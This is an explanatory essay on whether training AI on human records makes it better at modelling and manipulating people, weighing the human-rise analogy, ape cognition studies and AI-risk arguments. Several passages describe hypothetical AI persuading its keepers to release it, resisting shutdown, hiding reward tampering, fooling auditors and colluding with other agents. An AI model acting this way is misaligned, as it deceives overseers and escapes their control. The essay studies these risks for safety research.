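# Human training data as a source of AI skill in modelling and manipulating people

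## What does the rise of humans have to do with AI, and where does human data come in?

Companies train today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on vast amounts of material that people wrote, recorded or rated. The systems learn, among other things, to predict what people will write next and, to a disputed degree, what people believe, want and will agree to. Some people who study AI risk are reassured by the idea that AI grows out of human culture. Others fear that a system that understands human psychology well will find it easier to deceive and steer the people trying to control it. This dispute is part of a larger argument about AI that starts from the history of our own species.

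### The human-emergence analogy

The human-emergence analogy uses the way humans came to dominate other species to infer how advanced AI may come to relate to humans. One species of ape gained a cognitive advantage, and the future of its relatives now depends on it. AI may gain a similar advantage over us, and our future may then depend on AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes, he points out that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond the one we allow them.

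The research group AI Impacts, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, breaks the inference into steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects):

1. Humans control the world, and other animals do not, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" with abilities superior to ours comes along, control over what happens next will pass out of human hands, and little of the future's value will remain.
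3. AI will become that species.

Step 2 makes several assumptions. A system that could take control might not want to, and the history of apes doesn't show what an AI system will want. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* states more explicitly what has to go wrong: the system matches the smartest humans in every domain, pursues a goal that almost nobody shares, and will not accept correction or shutdown. The analogy is relevant to what happens once all three conditions are met, but it gives little reason to think they will be.

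In a 2015 version of this argument, quoted by AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals switched humanity off. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this better. Bostrom credits a specific ability, foreseeing what the other side will do, whereas most versions of the argument credit only "intelligence".

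*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the usual argument that tigers and gorillas are far stronger than we are but depend on us for their survival. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that less intelligent things have a poor track record of controlling more intelligent ones. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, also attributes our dominion over the planet to intelligence. But Hinton's claim rests on past cases, so its strength depends partly on how many there are.

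### What a single case can show

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. To estimate how likely a forty-year-old driver is to crash, an insurer looks at how often other forty-year-old drivers crashed. The simplest theory of probability is finite frequentism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* defines as identifying an attribute's probability with its relative frequency in the class. If *k* of *n* members have the attribute, its probability is *k*/*n*.

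This is a problem for small classes, because with *n* members the estimate can only be a multiple of 1/*n*, and with one member it can only be 0 or 1. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a coin tossed once, where the frequency of heads is 0 or 1 "whatever its bias". The class of species that gained a human-sized cognitive advantage over their relatives has one member, which went on to dominate. The frequency of dominance in that class is therefore 1/1, but this should not be read as certainty.

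Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a more sensible number. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it puts the chance of another success at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance is 1/2 with no trials, 2/3 after one success in one trial, and 11/12 after ten in ten. So a single precedent ought to move an undecided person a little. Even this is generous, because the rule assumes that both cases come from the same kind of process, and the dispute is about whether AI development resembles primate evolution.

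*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that the human case gives "a sample size of 1" and looks for other places where more and less intelligent animals live side by side. Chimpanzees share territory with leopards but do not rule them, and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that elephants have not obviously dominated beetles. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) adds that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. If humans and chimpanzees are counted as a fourth pair, the more intelligent side dominates in one case out of four.

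That 1/4 deserves no more trust than the 1/1, since nobody drew the pairs at random. A defender of the analogy can also reply that only a gap like the human one counts, one that crosses a threshold beyond which thinking becomes enormously useful. The LessWrong post suggests that such a threshold exists, but leaves open whether another lies between us and AI. The reply is fair, but it leaves only one case in the class again. This is the reference class problem, in which the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't avoid the problem, since that view and the other main accounts of probability each face a version of it.

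Carlsmith calls the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight", which seems about right, and uses it only as background. He bases his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 (about 5%, raised to more than 10% in 2022) on a separate argument with six premises about what developers will build, what goals the systems will have and whether anyone can correct them.

### Three critics, three complaints

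Matthew Barnett, who writes on the future of AI, objects to arguing from analogies. He accepts them as a way to explain an idea or paint a picture, but he thinks an analogy counts as evidence only when it belongs to a reference class that somebody has searched for properly, without favouring cases that evoke the desired image. Warnings about AI often compare it to a baby chimpanzee that is charming until it grows up and attacks its keeper, and Barnett asks why the animal is never a golden retriever. Other writers have answered that predictions without an explicit comparison tend to hide one, and that an analogy at least shows what a forecaster has in mind. They have a point, but this only makes analogies useful for locating a disagreement, not for settling it.

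In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding disputes the history behind the analogy between the rise of humans and the rise of AI. Vinding argues that humans differ from chimpanzees chiefly in having symbolic language and technology that each generation improves on. Gaining each of these was a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. A future AI might refine our physics, but it cannot repeat the move from no physics to physics. The leap also came late, between early humans and modern ones, and culture caused much of the advance that the analogy attributes to bigger brains.

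Vinding also doubts that human abilities span only a small part of the possible range, citing chess as an example. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner has about 300 points and the best human rating ever is 2882, while estimates put perfect play around 3600. The gap between beginner and champion is more than three times the gap between champion and perfect play. Vinding acknowledges that chess is one narrow game, and he does not present any of this as a reason for complacency.

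His argument is stronger against the idea that AI will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees than against the idea that AI could gain power over us. In one respect, it may even support the second idea. If accumulated culture made humans powerful, a system trained on the written part of that culture starts with a large share of it. A commenter under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* similarly argues that if people in 1950 had had today's code and computing power but no internet to train on, it is not obvious that they could have got a language model to do very much.

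Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, focuses on why humans rose so fast. In most species, almost everything an animal learns dies with it, and only genes pass on. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small learning updates per second, or roughly 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Once humans could hand down knowledge, passing on even one ten-thousandth of that learning would have let culture advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

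Pope argues that this explosion came from removing a bottleneck that AI development never had. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model directly, rather than running billions of steps of learning, discarding the result and keeping only a slight change to the blueprint. He therefore sees no reason to expect a sudden leap like the human one, though he allows that progress could become very fast, by a different mechanism, if AI systems start to do AI research. His argument does less to rule out a slower rise that could still end with humans no longer in charge.

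### Built on purpose

People who find the analogy too gloomy usually point to two differences between AI and early humans. One is that people design AI deliberately. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build intelligent machines. Developers can test a model before release, change it, or decide not to build it.

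This difference is real, but its size is hard to judge. Carlsmith calls it a substantial further question whether that control will be adequate. Campanella (2024) retells the gorilla story and finds no comfort in design, arguing that we risk making a machine that outsmarts us "not by accident, but by design". Deliberate design is reassuring only to the extent that the builders aim for safety and know how to achieve it, and much of what they aim for is greater capability. They also leave most of the details to the training process, so they can intend to build a system without intending everything it does.

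### Built from human records

The other difference is the source of the material. Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and moves on to the next stretch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the text for that model at more than 10 trillion tokens. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with example answers, human or automated ratings, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model underwent "substantial post-training" intended to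 make it an effective assistant that follows the company's statement of values. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article about an international scientific assessment of AI, reports that recent gains in ability come increasingly from post-training.

Human data is the text, recordings, game moves, ratings and other records that people produce and developers use to train AI systems. Examples include a recipe, a quarrel on a web forum, a chess game between two people, and a user's thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer. Anthropic (2026), in its summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, says that its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. The result from a program that checks a calculation is not human data, and neither is text that another AI model wrote. But OpenAI and Anthropic both list such "synthetic" text among their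 sources, and if the model that wrote it learned from people, the new model still picks up human habits of thought indirectly.

Early humans had no body of Neanderthal writing to learn from, as AI systems have ours. Barnett emphasizes this difference in his own expectations. He thinks AI systems that learn from our data and speak our languages will probably share many of our concepts and fit into existing society. On that view, the chimpanzee comparison is misleading because AI will be familiar to us.

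However, familiarity with people can be used to harm them as well as help them. A system that has learned from human records contains some kind of human model, which is whatever lets it predict what people think, feel, approve of or do. An assistant needs this model to work out what a vague request means, but a system at odds with its users could also use it to work out what they will believe. Carlsmith lists persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that give great power to whoever does them best, along with scientific research, engineering, and military and political strategy.

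Persuasion and manipulation overlap but are different. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A doctor who gets a patient to take his tablets by showing him a month of high blood-pressure readings has persuaded him. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. An estate agent who tells a nervous couple about an invented rival buyer to hurry them into an offer has both manipulated and persuaded them. A shop that hides its cancellation button manipulates its customers without persuading them of anything.

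Because people design AI deliberately, they have a chance to make it safer than an accident of evolution would be. The effect of training it on human data is less clear. Human records show both doctors caring for patients and estate agents persuading buyers, and a model that learns to predict those records learns from both. This could make AI less likely to do to humans what humans did to their evolutionary relatives, or it could make AI better at it.

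## What is the argument that human data makes AI more dangerous?

The argument that human data makes AI more dangerous is spread across a philosopher's lectures, a research institute's blog, press interviews and forum comments. The five steps below are reconstructed from several authors, none of whom sets out all five. After each step is a note on what would follow if it were false.

1. Early humans had no comparable model of the species they came to dominate. If they did, an AI that understands people has no advantage that early humans lacked, and human history does not understate the danger. The other steps survive, because they compare AI trained on human data with AI trained on something else.
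2. Learning to predict human records teaches a system to model people and their institutions. If the system picks up only the surface of how people write, human data is not the source of any dangerous skill. The argument also fails here if every capable system would soon learn as much about us by other means.
3. A system with such a model steers people better than an equally capable system without one. If not, the system understands people but gains no power over them, like a critic who can explain every swindler in Dickens but couldn't sell a raffle ticket.
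4. The gain is large enough to matter. If it is tiny, the argument is correct but nobody needs to act on it.
5. The safety that the same data brings does not outweigh the gain. If it does, human data gives AI a dangerous skill and we are still better off using it.

The claim that early humans took over without understanding their rivals is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If it is true, such understanding isn't necessary for taking over and may matter less than the argument requires. Bostrom's explanation, that humans won by foreseeing threats, suggests instead that they understood their rivals quite well. In that case, history does support the idea that understanding the other side brings power, but AI would have no new advantage. A defender can reply that early humans won without this understanding, and that AI will have it in addition to its other advantages. That is consistent,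 but the evidence that a model of humans brings power then has to come from somewhere other than prehistory.

Comparing "equally capable" systems is also difficult. Language models get much of their general ability from human text, so a system trained without it would be worse at persuasion and at almost everything else. A fair test would need two systems equally good at planning and mathematics, only one of which had learned about people.

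The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many factors that could make AI systems more manipulative, but finds limited evidence on how large the effects will be.

### A route to harm and the total risk

If the first four steps are correct, human data adds a route to harm. Whether it raises the total risk also depends on how likely a system is to take that route.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a system trained without human data has a 10% chance of ending up with aims that conflict with ours, and a system with such aims has a 20% chance of achieving them. The chance of disaster is then 10% × 20% = 2%. Now suppose human data teaches the system enough about our values to cut the first figure to 5%, and enough about our weaknesses to raise the second to 30%. A hostile system is now 1.5 times as likely to succeed, but the chance of disaster falls to 1.5%. If the second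 figure rose to 50% instead, the chance of disaster would rise to 2.5%.

If human data halves the chance of bad aims, the total risk rises only if the data also more than doubles a hostile system's chance of success. Nobody knows how large either effect is. The calculation also leaves out people who use an obedient system to manipulate others. The aims are then the user's, so good values in the system help only if they lead it to refuse.

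### Chalmers on information leaking in

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, gave an early version of the argument in a talk in October 2009. The talk was about the singularity, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, and how people might keep control of it. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, lists his rules. Developers should go slowly and create AI inside simulated worlds that have no exits and receive no input from outside. They need to watch what happens inside, but the simulated minds must not be able to see how the watchers react, because the minds could use that knowledge to persuade someone to let them out.

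Chalmers developed the idea in 2010. An AI that can talk to its makers has obvious ways to win its release, such as promising to cure diseases and listing the people who will die while they hesitate. If it understands human psychology, it has many more. Chalmers argued that even without a conversation, a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model much of our psychology, and could then behave in whatever way would lead its observers to release it. So developers must keep information about humans from reaching the system, as well as keep the system from getting out.

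He did not think they could do so completely. The people who design a simulated world leave traces of themselves in it, and a superintelligence might infer a good deal from those traces. He concluded that such a system would almost certainly escape if it wanted to, and that the precautions were more useful for the early, weaker stages.

This limits what the argument can show about human data, which matters most for systems that are capable enough to exploit an understanding of people but not to acquire one from limited evidence. For a system that can work out human psychology from the quirks of a simulation, a library of human writing does little more than save some time. A system too weak to plan an escape still can't escape with the library's help. How wide the range between these extremes is remains an open question, and Chalmers gave no estimate.

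Commercial developers have done the opposite of what he recommended. They first train a system on trillions of tokens of human text. In post-training, many also train it on people's ratings of its answers, which directly record how the watchers react.

### The transit system and the audit

The most detailed version of the argument is in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They begin by distinguishing what people want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving of a plan or finding that it looks good after an hour reading the documents. A human model, as they use the term, captures these procedures. One example is a system that accurately predicts whether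 people will say yes or no to a described outcome.

They ask the reader to imagine using a very capable AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The developers aren't sure that the AI is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, and then on stranger made-up cities to test whether it still works well. The designs look sensible and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. Should the developers now run the AI on the real city and build what it designs?

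Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far we can trust a design that looks good depends heavily on whether the AI has a model of humans. If the AI knows about tunnels, timetables and passenger flow but not what officials like to see, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good. If it also knows what officials like, the design may look good because it matches their preferences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI could produce 1,000 designs, 100 of them good, and that officials approve 90 of the good ones. If the AI has no model of people, bad designs pass only by luck, say 90 of the 900, so officials approve 180 designs, half of them good. If it has a model of people tuned to approval, 720 of the 900 bad designs might pass. Officials then approve 810 designs, of which 90, or 11%, are good. The officials are as careful as before, but a design they approve is now barely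 more likely to be good than one picked at random from the 1,000, which has a 10% chance.

Kumar and Garrabrant express the point in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities *X* and *Y* it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once *X* is known. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. A witness who always reports the toss correctly shares one bit with it, and a witness who guesses shares none.

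Here *X* is the AI's output and *Y* is the judgement of the people who check it. When the AI has a model of humans, *X* and *Y* share more information, so the check is less independent. For example, an accountant who opens one invoice in fifty will eventually catch a dishonest bookkeeper, unless the bookkeeper knows which invoices the accountant will open.

The AI does not need hostile aims to do this. The gorilla argument requires a system that pursues a goal almost nobody shares and resists correction, but an AI transit planner can mislead its inspectors simply because training rewarded whatever they approved. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. A pupil's exam mark reflects what she knows if she has learned the material, but practising on past papers makes it reflect how good she is at exams. As marks rise through such practice, they can have less to do with knowledge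 of the subject.

One objection is that people also want not to be fooled, so a good enough human model would include that wish and the AI would respect it. Kumar and Garrabrant agree that people have this preference, but point out that much then depends on the system learning it correctly and acting on it. If it doesn't do both, people should expect to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

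They also concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. When developers reject a strange design, fix the system and try again, they select for systems that get past them. This pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions, whereas in a system with a human model it acts continually while the system works.

The mutual information measure has its own weakness, because it counts how much information the system and its judges share regardless of what that information is about. Officials and planners both know that old people need lifts and that nurses travel at five in the morning. A transit planner that knew nothing about people would be independent of its inspectors but bad at its job. In the invented example, suppose that knowing about passengers raised the number of good designs from 100 to 500. Officials would then approve 450 good designs and, at the same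 rate of deception, 400 bad ones, so 53% of the approved designs would be good, slightly better than with no human model. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a transit system is for human use, and that it would be hard even to specify the task without modelling people. Their example shows that approval becomes weaker evidence when the quality of the work is held fixed, but it doesn't show that the work gets worse.

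### Bugs, and what lies close to manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary mistakes. Even with a correct theory of how to build safe AI, developers may write faulty code. The resulting behaviour will still depend on what the system knows, and it seems more dangerous if the system knows what people care about.

The simplest example in this argument is a sign error, which makes a program minimise what it should maximise. A puzzle-solving program with this error would be very bad at puzzles, but a program meant to maximise human welfare would be about the worst thing anyone could build. It could do that harm only because it contains an accurate account of human welfare. Another part of the argument is that an AI that cares about our values can be blackmailed with threats to the people it wants to protect, which wouldn't work on a system that cared only about puzzles.

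A faulty system might break into computers, hide what it is doing, or deceive or manipulate its operators. A good psychological model makes all of these easier because it lets the system infer what mistakes the operators will make, what loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to its behaviour. The paper describes human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". This means that a system that models people accurately is similar in design to one that manipulates them successfully, so a small error could turn the first into the second.

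They give two more reasons for caution that have little to do with manipulation. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own. They think the added danger from such parts is small, and they say none of their arguments is meant to be decisive.

In a recorded 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Garrabrant clarified what he meant by "close". He thought a system that models people could drift into manipulating them, but he mainly meant that an overseer looking inside the system would find it hard to tell modelling from manipulation. He guessed that twenty years of serious effort might enable people to distinguish a superintelligent system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about humans, but he had no hope that they could tell whether a system was modelling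 humans to manipulate them or for the purpose its designers intended.

For example, an assistant arranging a meeting might work out that Maria will agree to Thursday if the message mentions that her manager is coming. Mentioning this could be considerate, because she would want to know, or it could be pressure, because she finds it hard to refuse her manager. The prediction is the same either way, so an inspector who found it inside the system would learn little about whether the assistant was being considerate or applying pressure. If the assistant's only job were to calculate the load on a bridge, any prediction about Maria would be a warning sign, because the job wouldn't require one.

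On this reading, the danger of human models depends on how well people can inspect AI systems. Better tools for reading a model's internals would make modelling and manipulation less "close", even if the systems stayed the same. Shah was more optimistic about such oversight, but agreed that it gets harder as the task gets nearer to manipulation. Garrabrant, who worked hardest on this version of the argument, did not claim to have established that human data raises the total risk. A system that doesn't learn from people how to reason has to find its own way, which may be alien and hard to understand. He said that the two dangers differ in kind and that he didn't know which was greater.

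### Machiavelli in the training data

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote about AI systems in general, and suggested that a system trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop a model of humans than one trained in a computer-generated world. Most recent versions of the argument are about systems trained on human text.

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer, has made this argument in interviews. Fortune (2023) reports that he expects AI to be able to manipulate people into not switching it off, because it will have learned from every novel ever written, from Machiavelli and from "all the political connivances". In a later interview, quoted in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, he says that models pick up manipulative skills just by learning to predict the next word of documents on the web, because "people do a lot of manipulation".

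These remarks do not distinguish descriptions of manipulation from examples of it. Machiavelli and psychology textbooks describe manipulation, while a fraudulent email or a guilt-inducing letter to a relative is an example of it. A model that can continue such a message convincingly has in some sense learned to write one. Hinton's remark about learning by example fits these messages better than it fits Machiavelli. Records also sometimes include the reply, which gives a model evidence of what worked. But the web contains far more failed sales pitches than successful ones, and a model trained to predict documents learns to reproduce both, so something else has to favour the successful ones. Post-training might do this, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

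*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that developers can keep a narrow AI from escaping human control by itself, even if it is superhuman in its own field, by choosing training data that gives it no expertise in skills such as persuasion and hacking. Persuasion is thus one of the skills that a dangerous system needs. But so is hacking, which a system could learn from computer code and manuals while knowing very little about people. The paper also warns that AI agents with complementary skills might collude, in which case only one of them would need to be persuasive.

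The same paper describes an AI that could get more reward by tampering with the mechanism that delivers it. The AI doesn't need a deep understanding of the human mind to see that its operators may object if they notice, so even very simple knowledge about people can give it a motive to hide the tampering. Human data would mainly improve its skill at hiding it.

An exchange from January 2024 shows how easily both sides can use the same fact. *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) included a deliberately evocative picture of AI systems that people shape for human roles, and that are everywhere, helping us and offering friendship to hundreds of millions. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, said this sounds reassuring only because it makes readers think of children growing up among us. If the passage instead opened with incomprehensible alien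 minds whose opaque goals were loosely inspired by "a snapshot of the Internet containing lots of data on manipulating humans", he said, the news that they would be everywhere and offering friendship would be starkly worrying. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage a picture, not an argument.

Ruthenis's point was about rhetoric. He did not try to show that human data makes AI manipulative, but his reply weakens the quick inference that AI will be like us because it learned from us.

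Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, dispute that inference in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the book's online supplement. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar. This doesn't make her drunk, and if it did, her predictions would get worse because she would start to confuse one drunk with another. In the same way, they argue, a model that predicts millions of different people need not become like any of them. Humans often predict an angry friend by imagining being angry themselves, but this works because their brains are built alike, and a language model starts out with no such similarity to people.

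If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training on human records gives a model knowledge of people without giving it human character, which is the worst combination for anyone hoping that the data makes AI safer. But the actress already had a character of her own when she walked into the bar, whereas a model has none at the start of pretraining, so the story doesn't settle what kind of character, if any, the model will acquire. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that we shouldn't expect human-like character by default, and that anyone who thinks training can produce it needs to give a further argument.

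Other writers trace both the benefit and the danger to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI with a better theory of mind regarding humans understands our goals and values better, more or less by definition, and so is more able to act on them. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) also describes benefits, but argues that AI agents pose a greater risk of manipulating, deceiving or out-negotiating users as their inferences become more accurate and of higher order. For example, a first-order inference is that a seller wants £200,000 for her house. A second-order inference is that she believes the buyer intends to walk away at anything above £180,000, which is very useful to a buyer who would pay more.

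A model can become more able to act on someone's values without becoming more inclined to, and the inclination, not the ability, would have to outweigh the added skill at manipulation. Whether human data strengthens that inclination is hard to test, for the reason Kumar and Garrabrant gave about the transit system. Suppose a developer trains one model on human text and another on simulations, and people rate the first higher for honesty and kindness. The human text may have made that model kinder, or it may have taught the model what raters take for kindness.

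## Did early humans understand the species they came to dominate?

The argument begins with the claim that early humans had no model of the species they came to dominate comparable to what an AI system learns about us. Nobody can run psychology experiments on people who lived 100,000 years ago, so the evidence is indirect and comes from living children and apes, and from what people later did to animals and to one another.

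### The same tests for children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres and had grown up around people. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school, so reading and arithmetic lessons could not explain any advantage they had.

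The tests consisted of sixteen tasks, grouped into three physical and three social scales. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as its location changed, picking the larger of two quantities, and working out from a noise where food was. The social tasks involved copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated, understanding a gesture towards hidden food, or working out what a person had tried and failed to do. The table gives the share of correct answers.

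| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and the chimpanzees scored the same on the physical tasks (68%), but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones (74% against 36%). If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have scored higher on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special social skills for living in cultural groups and learning from them.

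Both halves of this result depend heavily on a single task. The causality scores are level only because 74% of the chimpanzees, but 23% of the children, used a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach. Each participant had only one try. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example.

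On the social tasks, about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees comes from copying demonstrated solutions. With copying excluded, the children still have a clear lead, averaging 68.5% to the chimpanzees' 48.5%. But the biggest difference is in learning from others, which is a different skill from predicting what a rival will do.

The experimenters were also all human, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes with another. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these tasks found no sign that this matters, and that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects. But the study couldn't show how well children understand chimpanzees. It supports the idea that humans are unusually good at understanding humans, but leaves open how well early humans understood other species.

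### Can apes tell that someone is mistaken?

Research on apes also helps show which abilities early humans inherited. If chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans all have an ability, the common ancestor of apes and humans probably had it too and passed it on.

Much of this research is about false beliefs. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic test. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. A child is then asked where Sally will look for it. To answer "the basket", the child has to ignore where she knows the marble is and go by where Sally believes it is.

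Apes can't answer such questions, so Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed films to 41 apes and tracked their eyes. In one version, a man watches somebody in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. After the man leaves, King Kong moves to the other haystack and then runs away. The man comes back with a stick and walks up between the haystacks, and for four and a half seconds his movements don't show which one he will hit. If an ape looks at the haystack where the man last saw King Kong, it may expect him to hit that one by mistake.

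The apes did tend to look there, but the effect was modest. The haystack film alone produced only a trend. When the researchers showed it to the same apes again, 19 looked first at the expected haystack and 12 at the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 28% of the time. The two rounds combined gave a statistically significant result. A second film, with a stone hidden under one of two boxes, gave clearer results. Over the two films, 22 apes that had followed the practice scenes averaged 0.95 first looks at the expected place and 0.41 at the other.

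An ape might do this without reading beliefs, if it had just learned that people search where they last saw something. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues designed a test to rule this out in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They let some apes get to know an opaque white cloth barrier, and others one that looked the same from a distance but could be seen through from close up. All the apes then watched a film in which a man hid behind such a barrier while a King Kong character moved and removed an object. Only the apes whose own barrier had been opaque spent more time looking at the box where the man had last seen the object. They had never watched anyone else use the barrier, so they seem to have drawn on their own experience of what they could see through it. However, the two groups didn't differ in where they looked first.

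Later studies have cast doubt on the method. Krupenye and colleagues adapted it from an experiment with infants, and *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) failed to reproduce the infant result and concluded that the set-up does not reliably get two-year-olds to predict what someone will do. A larger collaboration, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found that 703 adults looked in clearly different places depending on whether the person they were watching knew something or not, while the results for 521 toddlers were less conclusive. Toddlers grow up to understand beliefs, so their weak results may be due to the test as much as to their own limits. If the test is unreliable, apes' success on it isn't firm evidence that they understand beliefs.

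Other researchers have studied what apes do as well as where they look. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, had a person hide food under one of three cups while a bonobo watched. The bonobo's human partner sat behind a barrier that only sometimes had a window. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and faster, when the partner had not seen where the food went. The study tested only three bonobos, however. A published reply, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, draws on considerably larger samples and suggests that humans might be the only species to communicate based on what a partner knows.

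Simpler abilities are less disputed. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann et al., 2017) lists perceptions, goals and desires among the things that great apes understand about others. Kano and colleagues describe an experiment in which chimpanzees competing for food tried to steal it from behind a screen that their rival couldn't see through. Early humans probably had at least these abilities, and some of them work across species, since the apes in most of these studies were reading people. So the claim has to be that early humans' model of other animals was much poorer than the model of people that AI can learn from human data, not that they had no model at all.

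### A mind for dealing with other humans

According to the social-intelligence hypothesis, an influential explanation of primate intelligence, primates evolved intelligence mainly to cope with other members of their group. Unlike fruit, groupmates can form alliances, hide food or return favours, and they are about as clever as the animal trying to predict them. When some become cleverer, the rest must do the same to keep up. The main rival explanation is that primates needed intelligence to find seasonal fruit and get at food that is hard to extract.

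Herrmann and colleagues report that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to live in larger groups or have more grooming partners. They point out that this correlation doesn't show which mental skills the extra brain tissue provides. In their own version of the hypothesis, which gives more weight to culture, evolution favoured children who were good at understanding what other people meant and wanted, because human children depend on the people around them to learn a language, a set of tools and a way of getting food.

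If the hypothesis is right, it supports the claim that early humans had no special insight into the species they came to dominate, because their strongest mental abilities were for dealing with one another. But it would also mean that modelling other humans was important to their rise. Ten people can drive a herd into a trap only if someone persuades the other nine to turn up, take their places and trust that they'll get a share of the meat.

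An AI system that needs people to run its servers, sign its contracts or carry out its plans is partly in the position of an early human hunter who needed his neighbours' help. Our records teach it about how people think and behave, which early humans also had to understand to work together. Early humans used this understanding within their own species, whereas an AI system would use it on the species that currently holds power.

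### Other apes: dominance without persuasion

Humans came to control what happens to chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans without persuading them of anything. People cleared forest for crops, hunted with weapons no ape could match, and settled the land. Most of the harm was a side effect of other aims, and a farmer can destroy an ape's habitat without knowing the ape exists.

Commenters under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* disagree about which advantage came first. One says it was better weapons and thinks a bow and arrow is powerful enough. Another puts artificial shelter and food storage before weapons. A third credits the ability to remember many things and cooperate on a large scale, including across generations. None of them mentions understanding apes. Vinding also credits social learning and cooperation within the group.

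The timing supports them. One commenter puts the origin of our species at about 200,000 years ago and the beginning of farming at about 12,000 years ago. Another quotes the writer David Chapman, who says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That may be too strong, since early humans already had fire and spears. But people presumably had most of their talent for understanding minds long before they had much control over the planet, so the talent alone can't have given them that control.

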